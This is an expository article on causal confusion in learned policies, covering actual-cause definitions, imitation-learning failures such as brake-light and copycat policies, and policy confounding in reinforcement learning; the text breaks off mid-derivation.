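# Causal confusion in reinforcement learning and the use of actual-cause definitions to find the state factors that matter

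## State factors, causal models and the pusher example

Causal confusion occurs when a learned policy (a rule for choosing actions) relies on some part of its surroundings that correlated with the right action in training but did not determine it. This can happen whether the machine learned the policy by copying demonstrations (imitation learning) or by trial and error with a numerical reward (reinforcement learning). For example, a robot that learned to push blocks in a room where a chair always stood in the same corner may push badly once someone moves the chair, even though the chair has no effect on the task.

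One proposed remedy draws on a long effort in philosophy and computer science to define an actual cause, an event that helped bring about a particular outcome in a particular case. If a learner could work out that the robot's arm moved the block and that the chair had nothing to do with it, it might learn a policy that ignores the chair. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) proposes a definition of actual cause for this purpose. The paper's simplest test case has a pusher, a block and an obstacle on a line, and is small enough to write out in full.

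### States, actions and factors

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, write this as ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states, each a full description of the environment at one moment, and A is the set of actions. A step from one state to the next is called a transition, and the transition function P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. The reward function R gives a numerical reward for each step, and the discount factor γ sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. A policy, π, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest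 expected total of discounted rewards.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a shop's stockroom as a small example. The state is whether the stockroom is full, the action is whether to order, and the reward is the day's profit. Without randomness, the shop makes a profit if it orders when the stockroom is empty or doesn't order when it is full. Customer demand, price changes and human error make the outcome random.

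For most physical tasks, it is natural to split the state by object. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) write the state space as S = S₁ × … × S_N, with one component for each entity. Each component is a state factor, such as the position of a block or the position of the robot's gripper.

A Markov decision process is called factored when its state is split up like this and it specifies which factors each factor's next value depends on. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) traces the idea to work by Craig Boutilier and others in 1995. The original attraction was that large problems could be described compactly. Twenty factors with two values each make more than a million states, but if the next value of each factor depends on only three others, twenty tables of eight rows describe all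 the dynamics under a given action. Pitis and colleagues and Seitzer and colleagues both assume that the factors are given. Finding them in raw input, such as a camera image that isn't already divided into blocks and obstacles, is a separate problem.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

A table of transition probabilities can come from watching a system, and watching can mislead about what would happen if somebody stepped in and changed something. Structural causal models keep the two apart. In the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues use, which is Judea Pearl's, such a model has four parts:

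- endogenous variables V, which are the variables inside the model;
- exogenous variables U, which stand for outside influences that the model does not explain;
- one function for each endogenous variable, vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), which gives its value from the values of its direct causes (its "parents") and of the relevant exogenous variables;
- a probability distribution over U.

The arrow in the third item marks a one-way assignment from causes to effect, so the assignment cannot be rearranged like an ordinary equation. Drawing an arrow from each parent to each of its children gives the model's causal graph.

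Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the definition with a clinic that has two treatments, 0 and 1. Let U be a patient's age, scaled to run evenly from 0 to 1, let X be the treatment, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers. Their example leaves one coefficient open. Setting it to 0.1 gives these equations:

X ← 1 if U < 0.8, otherwise 0

Y ← 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.1·X, otherwise 0

The clinic's physicians gave treatment 0 only to the oldest patients, who would not have recovered on either treatment. In the observational records, 37.5% of the patients on treatment 1 recovered and none of the patients on treatment 0 did, which makes treatment 1 look far better.

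An intervention sets a variable X to a chosen value by replacing its equation in the model with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. In the example, 40% of patients recover if everyone gets treatment 0 and 30% if everyone gets treatment 1, which reverses the earlier ranking of the treatments.

A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened. Suppose a patient received treatment 1 and did not recover, and we want to know whether treatment 0 would have worked. We first use what we know about this patient to narrow the exogenous variable, age, to between 0.3 and 0.8. Then we set the treatment X to 0 and solve the equations again. The patient recovers if the age is below 0.4, which covers a fifth of the remaining range, so the probability of recovery is 20%. This differs from the 40% for the whole population because it takes into account what happened to this patient.

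Pearl arranges the three kinds of question as a ladder, with counterfactuals at the top and interventions as a step on the way to them. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), however, argue in *Counterfactual spaces* that counterfactuals and interventions are independent ideas. If a student skipped a revision class and failed, we can ask whether she would have passed if somebody had forced her to attend, or if she had attended by choice. The answers may differ, because a student who chooses to attend may be different in other ways too. The definitions of actual cause that Chuck and colleagues build on use counterfactuals in which the change is forced.

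A Markov decision process can be written as a structural causal model. Pitis and colleagues model one time step, using the current state factors, the components of the action, and the next state factors as variables, each with its own function and noise. The policy supplies the equation for the action, which is why *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) describes a decision process and a policy as together inducing a structural causal model. Intervening on the action then means overriding the policy for one step.

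### General and actual causation

"Obstacles can stop blocks" is a claim about general causation, which philosophers also call type causation. It describes how the environment works and holds even when no obstacle comes near a block. "This obstacle stopped this block" is a claim about actual causation, or token causation, which concerns one event.

General causal claims and claims about what caused a particular event do not settle each other. For example, smoking causes lung cancer, but a particular smoker's cancer may have come from asbestos. The equations in a structural causal model represent the general knowledge. Identifying an actual cause also requires the values the variables took on that occasion and a rule for deciding, from the equations and values, what counts as a cause.

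Finding a good rule has proved hard. Seitzer and colleagues call the question of when an agent's action caused an outcome "surprisingly non-trivial", and Chuck and colleagues describe definitions of actual cause as a subject of continuing research. Under the definition that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl set out in *Causes and Explanations*, every causal claim is relative to a particular model and context, so a variable left out of the model cannot be among the causes.

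### Edges that do nothing in most states

A causal graph is a poor guide to what happened on one occasion because its arrows show what could happen. Pitis and colleagues draw an arrow from one factor to another if changing the first would directly change the second in at least one situation, however unlikely. Any two billiard balls can collide, so every ball gets an arrow to every other, although hardly any of them touch on most time steps. The graph for a two-armed robot has arrows in both directions between the arms because they could bump into each other. Pitis and colleagues conclude that the graph is fully connected or nearly so in most practical cases, and that splitting the state into factors then seldom gains anything over treating it as a whole. Seitzer and colleagues start from the same fully connected graph and also expect no interaction between objects on most steps.

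What the graph leaves out is context-specific independence. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, gave it a formal definition. Let c be a context, meaning an assignment of particular values to some of the variables. Then X and Y are independent given Z in the context c if

P(X | Z, c, Y) = P(X | Z, c)

for every combination of values that has a positive probability. Ordinary conditional independence must hold for all values of the variables one conditions on. Here it need hold only for the values in c, and the same two variables may depend on each other in a different context. An arrow from Y to X that makes no difference in a given context is "vacuous" there, and one may delete it for as long as the context lasts.

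Their first example has a variable X with three two-valued parents, U, V and W. A full table would need eight rows, but five distributions are enough because X has the same distribution whenever U is true, whatever V and W are. The arrows from V and W stay in the graph because X can still depend on them when U is false.

When the variables are positions in space, fixing them to exact values picks out a narrow context. Pitis and colleagues instead allow a context to be any region of states and actions. For the two-armed robot, they take the region in which the arms are too far apart to touch. Within that region, the graph splits into two separate halves, one for each arm. They call the result a local causal model. Chuck and colleagues use a closely related idea, invariant preimages, which are sets of states where the outcome depends only on a chosen subset of the factors.

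### The discrete pusher

Chuck and colleagues describe their example in a continuous and a discrete version, and the discrete one permits exact answers. It has three variables: the position of the pusher, the position of the obstacle and the final position of the block. Pusher and obstacle each take a whole-number position from 0 to 1000. The block starts at 500. If the pusher is at 499 or 500 it is close enough to push, and the block ends two places beyond the pusher's starting position unless the obstacle is in the way. From anywhere else the pusher has no effect. These are all the outcomes:

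| Pusher | Obstacle | Final position of the block |
|---|---|---|
| 499 | anywhere except 501 | 501 |
| 499 | 501 | 500 |
| 500 | anywhere except 501 or 502 | 502 |
| 500 | 501 | 500 |
| 500 | 502 | 501 |
| anywhere except 499 or 500 | anywhere | 500 |

The table defines all of the model's physics. It allows an obstacle to sit at 500, on top of the block, without affecting the push, which no real obstacle could do. The model has no exogenous variables, and therefore no randomness, so the two positions determine the result. The block's starting position is a constant in this model, so it cannot be a cause, although it could be one in a different model.

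In the observed case the pusher is at 499, the obstacle is at 200, and the block ends at 501.

Because there are no exogenous variables to infer, counterfactuals can be read directly from the table. If the obstacle had been at 700, the block would still have ended at 501. The block would have stayed at 500 if the obstacle had been at 501 or if the pusher had been at 300. Moving the pusher to any of its other 1,000 positions would have changed the outcome, but only one of the obstacle's other 1,000 positions would have done so.

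The obstacle interferes with a push in only three of the environment's 1,001 × 1,001 states (a little over a million), but those three are enough to put an arrow from obstacle to block in the causal graph. When the pusher is at 300, the arrow is vacuous in Boutilier and colleagues' sense, since no position of the obstacle makes a difference. When the pusher is at 499, the arrow is not vacuous, because an obstacle at 501 does make a difference. If the pusher is at 499 and we consider only obstacle positions other than 501, the block is again independent of the obstacle. So even in an environment this simple, whether the obstacle "matters" in the observed case depends on which alternatives one considers.

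The pusher's position is an obvious candidate for what caused the block to end at 501. The obstacle's position is a less obvious candidate, and it is the one that tests definitions of actual cause.

### What a policy depends on and what determined a transition

Which factors determined a transition depends on the environment's equations and the values that the variables had, and it stays the same whichever policy chose the action. Causal confusion, however, is a property of a policy. A policy depends on a factor if, in some state, changing that factor alone changes the policy's action or its probabilities of acting. One can check this without running the environment, by altering the policy's input and recording its output.

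A list of a transition's actual causes is not enough to distinguish a sound policy from a causally confused one. Suppose the pusher could wait instead of pushing, and that it could follow either of two policies. The first pushes whenever the way is clear. The second pushes only when the obstacle is at exactly 200, because the obstacle stood there in every training run. Both policies depend on the obstacle's position. This is sensible in the first policy, which needs the position even on steps when the obstacle is hundreds of places away, but it is causal confusion in the second. In the observed case, both policies push, the block ends at 501, and any list of the actual causes of that transition is the same for both.

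Chuck and colleagues attribute causal confusion, along with several other failures of reinforcement learning, to learners not identifying and exploiting the causal relationships that hold in a specific state. They may be right, since a learner with information about which factors had acted on the block, across many transitions and obstacle positions, would have reason to ignore some factors and use others only in certain states. But the experiments in their paper compare inferred causes with known ones, which tests the inferences about transitions but not the resulting policy. Showing that these inferences reduce causal confusion requires a separate experiment that trains policies with and without the inferred causes and then changes a factor that should not matter.

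## Causal confusion in policies copied from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to copy a demonstrator. It trains a neural network on recordings of what an expert saw and did at each moment, until the network's outputs match the expert's actions. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same method used to train networks to label photographs. It needs no reward and no contact with the environment, but it cannot distinguish the expert's reasons for an action from things that merely accompanied it.

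### The brake light

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain the danger with an imaginary example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both networks match the recordings closely, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road.

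In the recordings, the expert sees a pedestrian and brakes, and the light comes on. The light is on exactly when the expert is braking, so a network that brakes when the light is on makes very few errors. A small lamp in a fixed place is probably also easier to detect than a pedestrian. Testing the network on recordings held out from training doesn't expose the mistake, because the expert is driving in those too and the light still matches the braking. When the network itself is driving and a pedestrian steps out, the light is off because the network hasn't braked, so the network doesn't brake.

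A network can always ignore an input, so adding the dashboard cannot raise the lowest error achievable on the recordings. But the network can now also reach a low error by a method that works only while the expert is driving, and nothing in training discourages this. More input can therefore make a policy worse while its loss on held-out demonstrations stays low or falls.

In De Haan and colleagues' causal graph, the previous state and action influence every factor of the current state, and some of those factors influence the expert's current action. The rest are nuisance variables, which correlate with the action only through the past. Cloning estimates P(A | X), the probability of the expert's action A given an observed state X. A policy that will encounter states the expert did not produce needs P(A | do(X)), where "do" means that X was set by intervention. For example, if a mechanic switched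 the brake light on by hand, the expert would drive on as before.

Statistics computed from the recordings alone may not reveal which factors are nuisance variables. De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They added the previous action to the state as a nuisance variable and measured mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another. The two true causes of the expert's action gave 0.377 and 0.707 bits about it, and the nuisance variable gave 0.654. A common test measures how much information each factor adds once the past is known. On this test, all three factors scored below 0.03 bits, and the nuisance variable scored highest. The test fails here because the two true causes, the car's position and speed, follow exactly from the previous state and action, so they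 add no information.

### Adding the previous action to the input

De Haan and colleagues ran experiments on MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning. In the "confounded" version of each task, the imitator also received the previous action, either as an extra number in the state or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screens had no symbol. Both versions used the same demonstrations and network design.

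The paper plots the rewards as curves and gives no table of scores. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies that did not see the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had the lower held-out loss but earned less reward.

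Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, later used behavioural cloning to train networks on human play in fifteen Atari games, with and without the same kind of symbol. They trained eight networks for each condition and tested each network a hundred times. The mean score was lower with the symbol in all fifteen games. It fell from 8,645.8 to 3,597.1 in Qbert and from 5,661.5 to 4,270.2 in UpNDown, but only from 22.43 to 22.14 in Freeway. The median drop works out at about 26%.

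A record of the recent past can reveal the previous action even when the image doesn't show it. De Haan and colleagues reprint results by Dequan Wang and others, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Giving the policy the car's recent path lowered its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 0.989 to 0.834 on held-out data. But when the policies drove, the distance measure fell from 268.95 to 144.92 and collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49. The collision figures have wide margins, ±2.55 and ±5.72.

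### Searching for the right inputs

The remedy in the 2019 paper starts from the fact that a state with n factors has 2ⁿ subsets, any of which might be the one the expert uses. Each subset corresponds to a candidate causal graph. De Haan and colleagues write it as a mask G, a vector with a one for every factor the policy may see and a zero for every other, and train a single network f on

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

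where ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element and the square brackets join them end to end. The network receives G as well as the masked state, so it can tell a factor whose value is zero from a factor that is hidden. During training the masks are random. The finished network therefore contains an imitation policy for every subset, including one that reads the brake light and one that can't.

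Choosing among them requires evidence that the recordings don't contain. There are two ways to get it, and the first is to run the policies. The learner draws a mask, runs the policy for that mask for an episode and records the total reward. It then fits a linear model that weights each factor by how much reward came with seeing it, draws the next mask with a preference for highly weighted factors, and repeats. The linear model needs only one weight per factor and a constant, while evaluating every mask separately would require 2ⁿ estimates. But the model assumes that the value of seeing one factor does not depend on which others are visible.

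The other way is to ask the expert. The learner collects states, finds those where the policies for different masks differ most, and asks what the expert would do there. A state with the brake light on and an empty road would be useful to ask about, because the expert would keep driving, which is evidence against every policy that brakes for the light.

On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies identified the correct mask and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. Expert queries also found the correct mask but recovered less of the reward. DAgger, an older method that repeatedly asks the expert to label states the learner has reached, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Running the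 policies then matched the unconfounded result on Pong and UpNDown and improved the result on Enduro. Expert queries did not help on any game.

The method depends on starting with the right factors. When de Haan and colleagues rotated the MountainCar state so that each number mixed causes with the nuisance variable, the reward was −145 after 30 episodes, compared with −137 for the unmixed state, and −165 after 20 expert queries, compared with −140. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, also assume separate factors, but their method needs no expert queries or rewards. It chooses the mask by intervening on the system's initial state, and they prove that under certain assumptions it never hides a factor the expert uses. They applied it to two small control problems, CartPole and Reacher.

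A mask of this kind is the same in every state of the task. In the pusher example, it would have to leave the obstacle visible, so it could not rule out the policy that pushes only when the obstacle is at exactly 200. A mask that changed from state to state might rule out that policy, but choosing one would require information about which factors matter in each state.

### Copycat policies

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) treat the previous action as a separate problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* because it is such a common nuisance variable. They observe that the 2019 experiments were all of this type. Their example is a car waiting at a red light. Suppose a recording has 100 frames of braking followed by 100 frames of driving. A policy that repeats the expert's last action is wrong in one of 199 predictions (about 0.5%). A policy that looks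 at the traffic light but misreads 2% of frames has four times the error. The first policy scores better on recorded data, but when it drives the car, it keeps repeating the braking action and never leaves the junction.

Wen and colleagues expect copycat policies to arise when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the network can recover past actions from its input. The second condition is easy to meet by accident. A single camera frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, so designers add earlier frames, and two consecutive frames often reveal what the driver just did.

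In one test for copying, policies were cloned from experts on six simulated robot tasks, with the two most recent observations as input. A small network was then trained to predict each action from the nine before it. A copycat's actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and the clones' actions were easier to predict in all six tasks. The mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone on Hopper, and 0.693 and 0.018 on Humanoid. Some clones trained on HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move. Across the six tasks, clones whose actions had become more predictable also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward, though six tasks are weak evidence of a correlation.

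Wen and colleagues address this confusion by training two networks with opposing objectives. The first encodes the observations, and the policy chooses its action from that encoding. The second is trained to predict the previous action from the encoding, while the first is trained to make that prediction fail. Removing all information about the previous action would be a mistake, because that action is a good predictor of the next one. The second network therefore also receives the expert's current action, so the training does not reward the first network for removing information that the two actions share. They report significant improvements on a range of tasks in which the policy observes only part of the state. The method needs only recorded demonstrations, but its users have to know the nuisance variable in advance.

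### Hiding objects and following the expert's gaze

Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) introduced OREO, which doesn't require this knowledge, in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. It uses an image-compression network that assigns each region of a picture one of a fixed set of codes, and regions with the same code tend to belong to the same object. During training, OREO picks codes at random and hides every region that has them. A policy that relied only on the symbol in the corner of the screen would do badly whenever the symbol was hidden, so the policy has to learn from the rest of the picture too. However, nothing in the method favours the ball over the symbol.

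GABRIL, the method of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, gets that preference from the expert's eyes. They recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing Atari games and 71 minutes of driving in CARLA, a driving simulator, with an eye tracker under the screen. For each frame, they built a map that is bright where the player was looking and fainter where the player looked a few frames earlier or later. Training then minimises

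L = L_BC + λ·L_GP

where L_BC is the usual cloning loss, L_GP is the squared difference between the gaze map and a map of where the network's image-processing layers are most active, and λ sets the balance between them. The finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

They measured each method by its percentage gain over plain cloning, averaged over the fifteen games:

| Method | Ordinary games | Previous action shown |
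|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO and GABRIL together | 21.9% | 29.3% |

The 179% figure for Atari in the paper's abstract compares GABRIL's gain with other methods' gains and isn't an increase in score. In CARLA, GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones.

GABRIL's larger gain when the symbol is on the screen suggests that gaze reduces reliance on the symbol. Even so, in eleven of the fifteen games, GABRIL with the symbol on the screen scored lower than plain cloning without it. The method also assumes that nuisance variables don't attract the expert's gaze, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that people get distracted. They didn't design it for copycat policies that infer the last action from a series of frames. In that case, the misleading information may be in the movement of the same objects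 the player is watching.

### Camera viewpoints in robot data

More data does not necessarily solve the problem. Developers use Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot demonstrations, to train "generalist" policies that take camera images and a written instruction and are meant to handle many tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three went for a Coke can instead. The spoon and can tasks come from visually distinct parts of the collection, and Xing and colleagues conclude that the policies were responding to the scene and ignoring the instruction.

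They explain the correlation with a simple model. Take two datasets of equal size with no tasks and no viewpoints in common, and suppose that within each one the task u and the viewpoint v are independent. Seeing the viewpoint tells you which dataset you are in, which is one bit of information about the task, so I(u,v) = 1. The entropy H, which measures variety in bits, is one bit for the choice of dataset plus the average variety within the two. Dividing the shared information by the average of H(u) and H(v) gives

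2·I(u,v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the datasets, two for tasks and two for viewpoints. With one task and one viewpoint in each dataset, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint gives the task away completely. With four equally likely tasks and four equally likely viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the result falls to one third.

This shows that diversity weakens the shortcut, as Xing and colleagues conclude, but only in relative terms, because the viewpoint still provides a full bit of information in both cases. Removing that bit requires overlap between the datasets, which is the subject of their second formula.

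Their simulated experiments varied one property of the data at a time. Each model learned from two datasets, each pairing one set of object positions with one range of camera viewpoints, and was then tested with the pairings swapped. With little diversity, the models failed completely. When viewpoints varied more within each dataset, or were closer between the two, all three models tested had some successes, including π0, which had already trained on large robot datasets. But increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten while giving each task its own viewpoint reduced the success of one model, MiniVLA, on unfamiliar combinations to zero.

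Xing and colleagues also trained π0 further on a real robot arm, with one object always filmed by one camera and a second object by another. When the cameras were swapped, its success rate was 0.2, and human assessors scored it 0.6 for following the viewpoint instead of the instruction. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, raised the success rate to 0.75 and lowered the shortcut score to 0. Adding artificial images of each scene from the other camera's position instead gave a success rate of 0.55 and a shortcut score of 0.15. Part of the third object's effect may come from the extra training data, but the artificial images removed most of the shortcut without adding any new behaviour. Xing and colleagues describe their real-world tests as limited in scale.

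### The covariate-shift objection

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that cloned policies latch on to past actions but doubt that the problem is causal, and attribute it instead to too little data or too limited a network. They argue that a confounder misleads when it is hidden, whereas the learner in the 2019 experiments can observe the supposed confounder, which is the previous state and action. With unlimited recordings that covered every combination of inputs, and a network able to represent the expert's policy, cloning would recover that policy. The recordings would include many frames in which the driver had just braked but the road was now clear, so the network would learn to release the brake.

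Covariate shift, a difference between the inputs seen in training and those met in use, turns a small error into a failure. The shift occurs because each action changes the next input. If a policy errs on a fraction ε of steps in states the expert visits, and an episode lasts T steps, the expected number of errors grows as T²ε in the worst case, because one error can lead to unfamiliar states where more follow. If the expert can supply the correct actions for the states the learner reaches, and mistakes can be corrected quickly, the number grows only as Tε. For an error rate of 0.001 and an episode of 1,000 steps, T²ε is 1,000 errors and Tε is one.

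Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on standard control tasks from 25 demonstrations each, with and without the previous action in the input. These are some of the mean rewards:

| Task | Expert | Cloning | Cloning with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500.0 | 500.0 | 500.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,514.6 | 4,388.4 | 4,338.1 |
| Ant | 4,185.9 | 3,352.9 | 2,919.2 |
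| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

The previous action made little difference except in Ant and Walker2d, where rewards varied so widely between runs that the drops are hard to interpret. Spencer and colleagues also report that they repeated experiments in which others had found poor cloning, including the 2019 ones, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks.

Some of de Haan and colleagues' own findings fit the objection. They tested GAIL, a method that runs the policy in the environment and trains it until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from the expert's. GAIL has no causal graph, but it trains on the states its own actions lead to, and its learning curves were about the same whether or not the policy's input included the previous action.

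The objection is weaker where the learner can't see everything the expert saw. Suppose a driver hears a cyclist's bell, which the camera does not record, and brakes for several seconds. The bell explains both why the brake light is on and why the driver is still braking. The light therefore helps predict what the expert will do, even given everything else in the recording, and training on more recordings would only reinforce the network's use of it. Spencer and colleagues agree that a hidden confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data. They did not run experiments on partly observed tasks, where Wen and colleagues found copycat policies.

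Training a larger network on many more demonstrations, covering more varied states, can help show why the extra input does harm. If the harm fades, the cause was limited data or a limited network, and if it levels off above zero, a hidden factor is probably involved. The 2019 curves are ambiguous, since some confounded policies caught up when given more demonstrations and others had not by the end of the range tested.

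A second test checks for feedback by replacing the previous action in the policy's input, as it drives, with the one the expert would have taken. If the policy then drives well, its own actions had been contributing to its errors. The test would show no feedback in the robot arm's case, because the arm's movements don't affect the camera's position. The arm's failure is a covariate shift without feedback, and no number of extra demonstrations with the original pairings would fix it, because the swapped combinations would still be missing.

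All these cases count as causal confusion in the sense used here, but researchers disagree about what is needed to fix it. Spencer and colleagues propose giving more weight to demonstrations from states that the learner visits often, using a simulator to identify those states. They prove that this limits the growth of errors, provided the expert visits every state that the learner will reach. Plain cloning already did so well on their benchmarks that they had little room to show an improvement in practice. Reweighting the same demonstrations won't reveal a hidden confounder, so in that case the learner would need new evidence from an expert or from acting in the environment.

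## Irrelevant factors in policies learned by trial and error

An imitator learns only from somebody else's actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent (the program that chooses the actions) presses the brake itself and records what follows, so each action is an intervention, like a small experiment. Trial and error can therefore give sound estimates of what actions do, but it doesn't prevent causal confusion about which state factors matter.

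### What an agent learns from its own actions

Schulte and Poupart (2025) argue in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* that causal methods are most useful when the data come from a policy that used observations the learner lacks. They also argue that in online learning, where the agent gathers its own data, ordinary conditional probabilities are already causal.

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives an earlier version of the argument, using the example of a hockey player. The player is healthy or injured, and near the goal or far from it, and the goalkeeper is healthy or injured. Each of these conditions has a probability of one half. The player shoots only when healthy and near the goal, and scores only if the goalkeeper is injured.

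A coach who can't see players' injuries looks up past shots from near the goal and finds that half went in. If the coach now orders a player near the goal to shoot, the chance of scoring is only a quarter, because half the players who might get the order are injured. The past success rate was higher because players were more likely to shoot when they were healthy. A player who knows that he is healthy and near the goal has a one-half chance of scoring whether he decides to shoot or somebody makes him.

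The general result is that if the observations X include every direct cause of the action A, then

P(Y | X, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X, A = a)

for any outcome Y. Once everything that influenced the choice is fixed, the choice gives no further information about hidden circumstances. An agent exploring online meets this condition because its policy can respond only to what the agent itself observes. So does an agent that trains on stored records of its own earlier behaviour, or one that studies other players' games of Go, where everybody sees the whole board.

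The result covers predictions made before the outcome is known. Schulte and Poupart show that answering questions asked in hindsight, such as "I failed to score, so what if I had shot instead of passing?", requires a causal model even in online learning, because the outcome can be evidence about things the player couldn't see. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of asking whether hard braking prevented an accident. Definitions of actual cause address such questions, so they could still be useful to an agent that learns online.

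The result also covers only interventions on the action, whereas causal confusion appears when someone changes a state factor, such as by moving a chair. The equation holds only if X remains the full set of observations that the action depends on, but a neural network may learn to ignore some of them. An agent also cannot estimate probabilities for states it never visits.

### The key and the corridor

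*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how an agent's own routine can create a misleading correlation, which it calls policy confounding. In one example, an agent must fetch a key before opening a door. In the version in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), the agent moves left or right along a corridor with positions numbered 0 to 6. The key is near the left end and the door is at the right end. The agent observes its position and a bit that is 1 if it has the key. It earns 1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without, and it loses 0.01 per step.

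Every training episode starts at position 2. The best policy is to go left for the key and then right to the door, so an agent that follows it always has the key at positions 3 to 6. A network can therefore ignore the key bit at those positions without losing any reward. Position stands in for the key, much as the brake light stood in for the pedestrian. Suau then tests the agent by starting it at position 6 without the key. An agent that relies on position alone goes straight to the door and earns nothing.

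This agent chose all its own actions, and its estimate that moving right from position 6 earns a reward of 1 was correct for almost every visit it had made there. The estimate fails only when someone brings the agent to position 6 by another route.

The formal definition compares these two situations. A representation Φ keeps some of the factors of a state s and drops the rest, so Φ(s) might be the position alone. Several states can then look the same. R^π(Φ(s), a) is the reward for action a in those of the matching states that the policy π visits. R^π(do(Φ(s)), a) is the reward when Φ(s) is set by intervention, which brings in all the matching states, visited or not. Pr^π is the corresponding probability of the next representation. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some states sₜ and sₜ₊₁ and some action aₜ,

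R^π(Φ(sₜ), aₜ) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(sₜ)), aₜ)

or

Pr^π(Φ(sₜ₊₁) | Φ(sₜ), aₜ) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(sₜ₊₁) | do(Φ(sₜ)), aₜ).

In the corridor, when the representation keeps only the position, moving right from position 6 earns a reward of 1 under the best policy. Under the intervention, it earns 1 or 0, depending on whether the agent has the key. The definition therefore uses an intervention on a state factor, which Schulte and Poupart's result does not cover.

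Suau and colleagues call a representation Markov if it is enough to predict rewards and its own next value in every state, and π-Markov if it is enough in the states that the policy π visits. They prove that if a π-Markov representation has fewer factors than a minimal Markov one, then π has confounded it. For example, an agent that always stays where it is needs no factors. They also prove that the smallest representation for a given policy can include factors that no minimal Markov representation contains. Policy confounding can therefore make an agent rely on an irrelevant factor as well as ignore a relevant one.

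They tested for the effect in three small grid worlds. In the key task from 2023, the agent must infer from its past positions whether it has the key. In Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must go to the goal of that colour at the far end. Once it always takes one path for green and another for purple, its position reveals which goal is correct and it can forget the signal. In the test version, a patch of ice slides the agent from one path to the other. In Diversion, the agent observes its row and column throughout, but its usual path never enters the bottom row, so it can ignore its row coordinate until a diversion forces it into that row.

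Suau and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN. PPO learns only from data that its current policy has just collected, while DQN learns from a store of past experience called a replay buffer. In all three worlds, PPO's results in the altered version improved at first and then fell as the policy settled into a routine. DQN kept performing optimally because its buffer still held episodes from earlier policies that had explored more. When the buffer in Frozen T-Maze was cut from 100,000 experiences to the latest 10,000, DQN's results in the altered maze fell too. Having the agent act at random 10% of the time prevented this, even with the small buffer.

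Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also worked in Frozen T-Maze, but not in the key task. This may be because even a fairly erratic agent rarely reaches position 6 without the key. In the 2025 version of the task, an agent that chooses the best action 80% of the time has the key on 99.7% of its visits to that position. Suau and colleagues built these worlds to expose the problem and did not establish how often it occurs in realistic tasks.

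### What the advantage function does

PPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the probability of each action according to a score. The score can be the action value Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. Most policy-gradient methods subtract V(s), the expected total reward from s under the current policy, to make the updates less noisy. The result, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is called the advantage. Suau argues that subtracting V(s) also weakens policy confounding.

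Suppose the agent's representation is Φ, so that the value it subtracts is an average over all the states that look the same. Suau proves that

A_Φ(s, a) = (1 − P^π(s, a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

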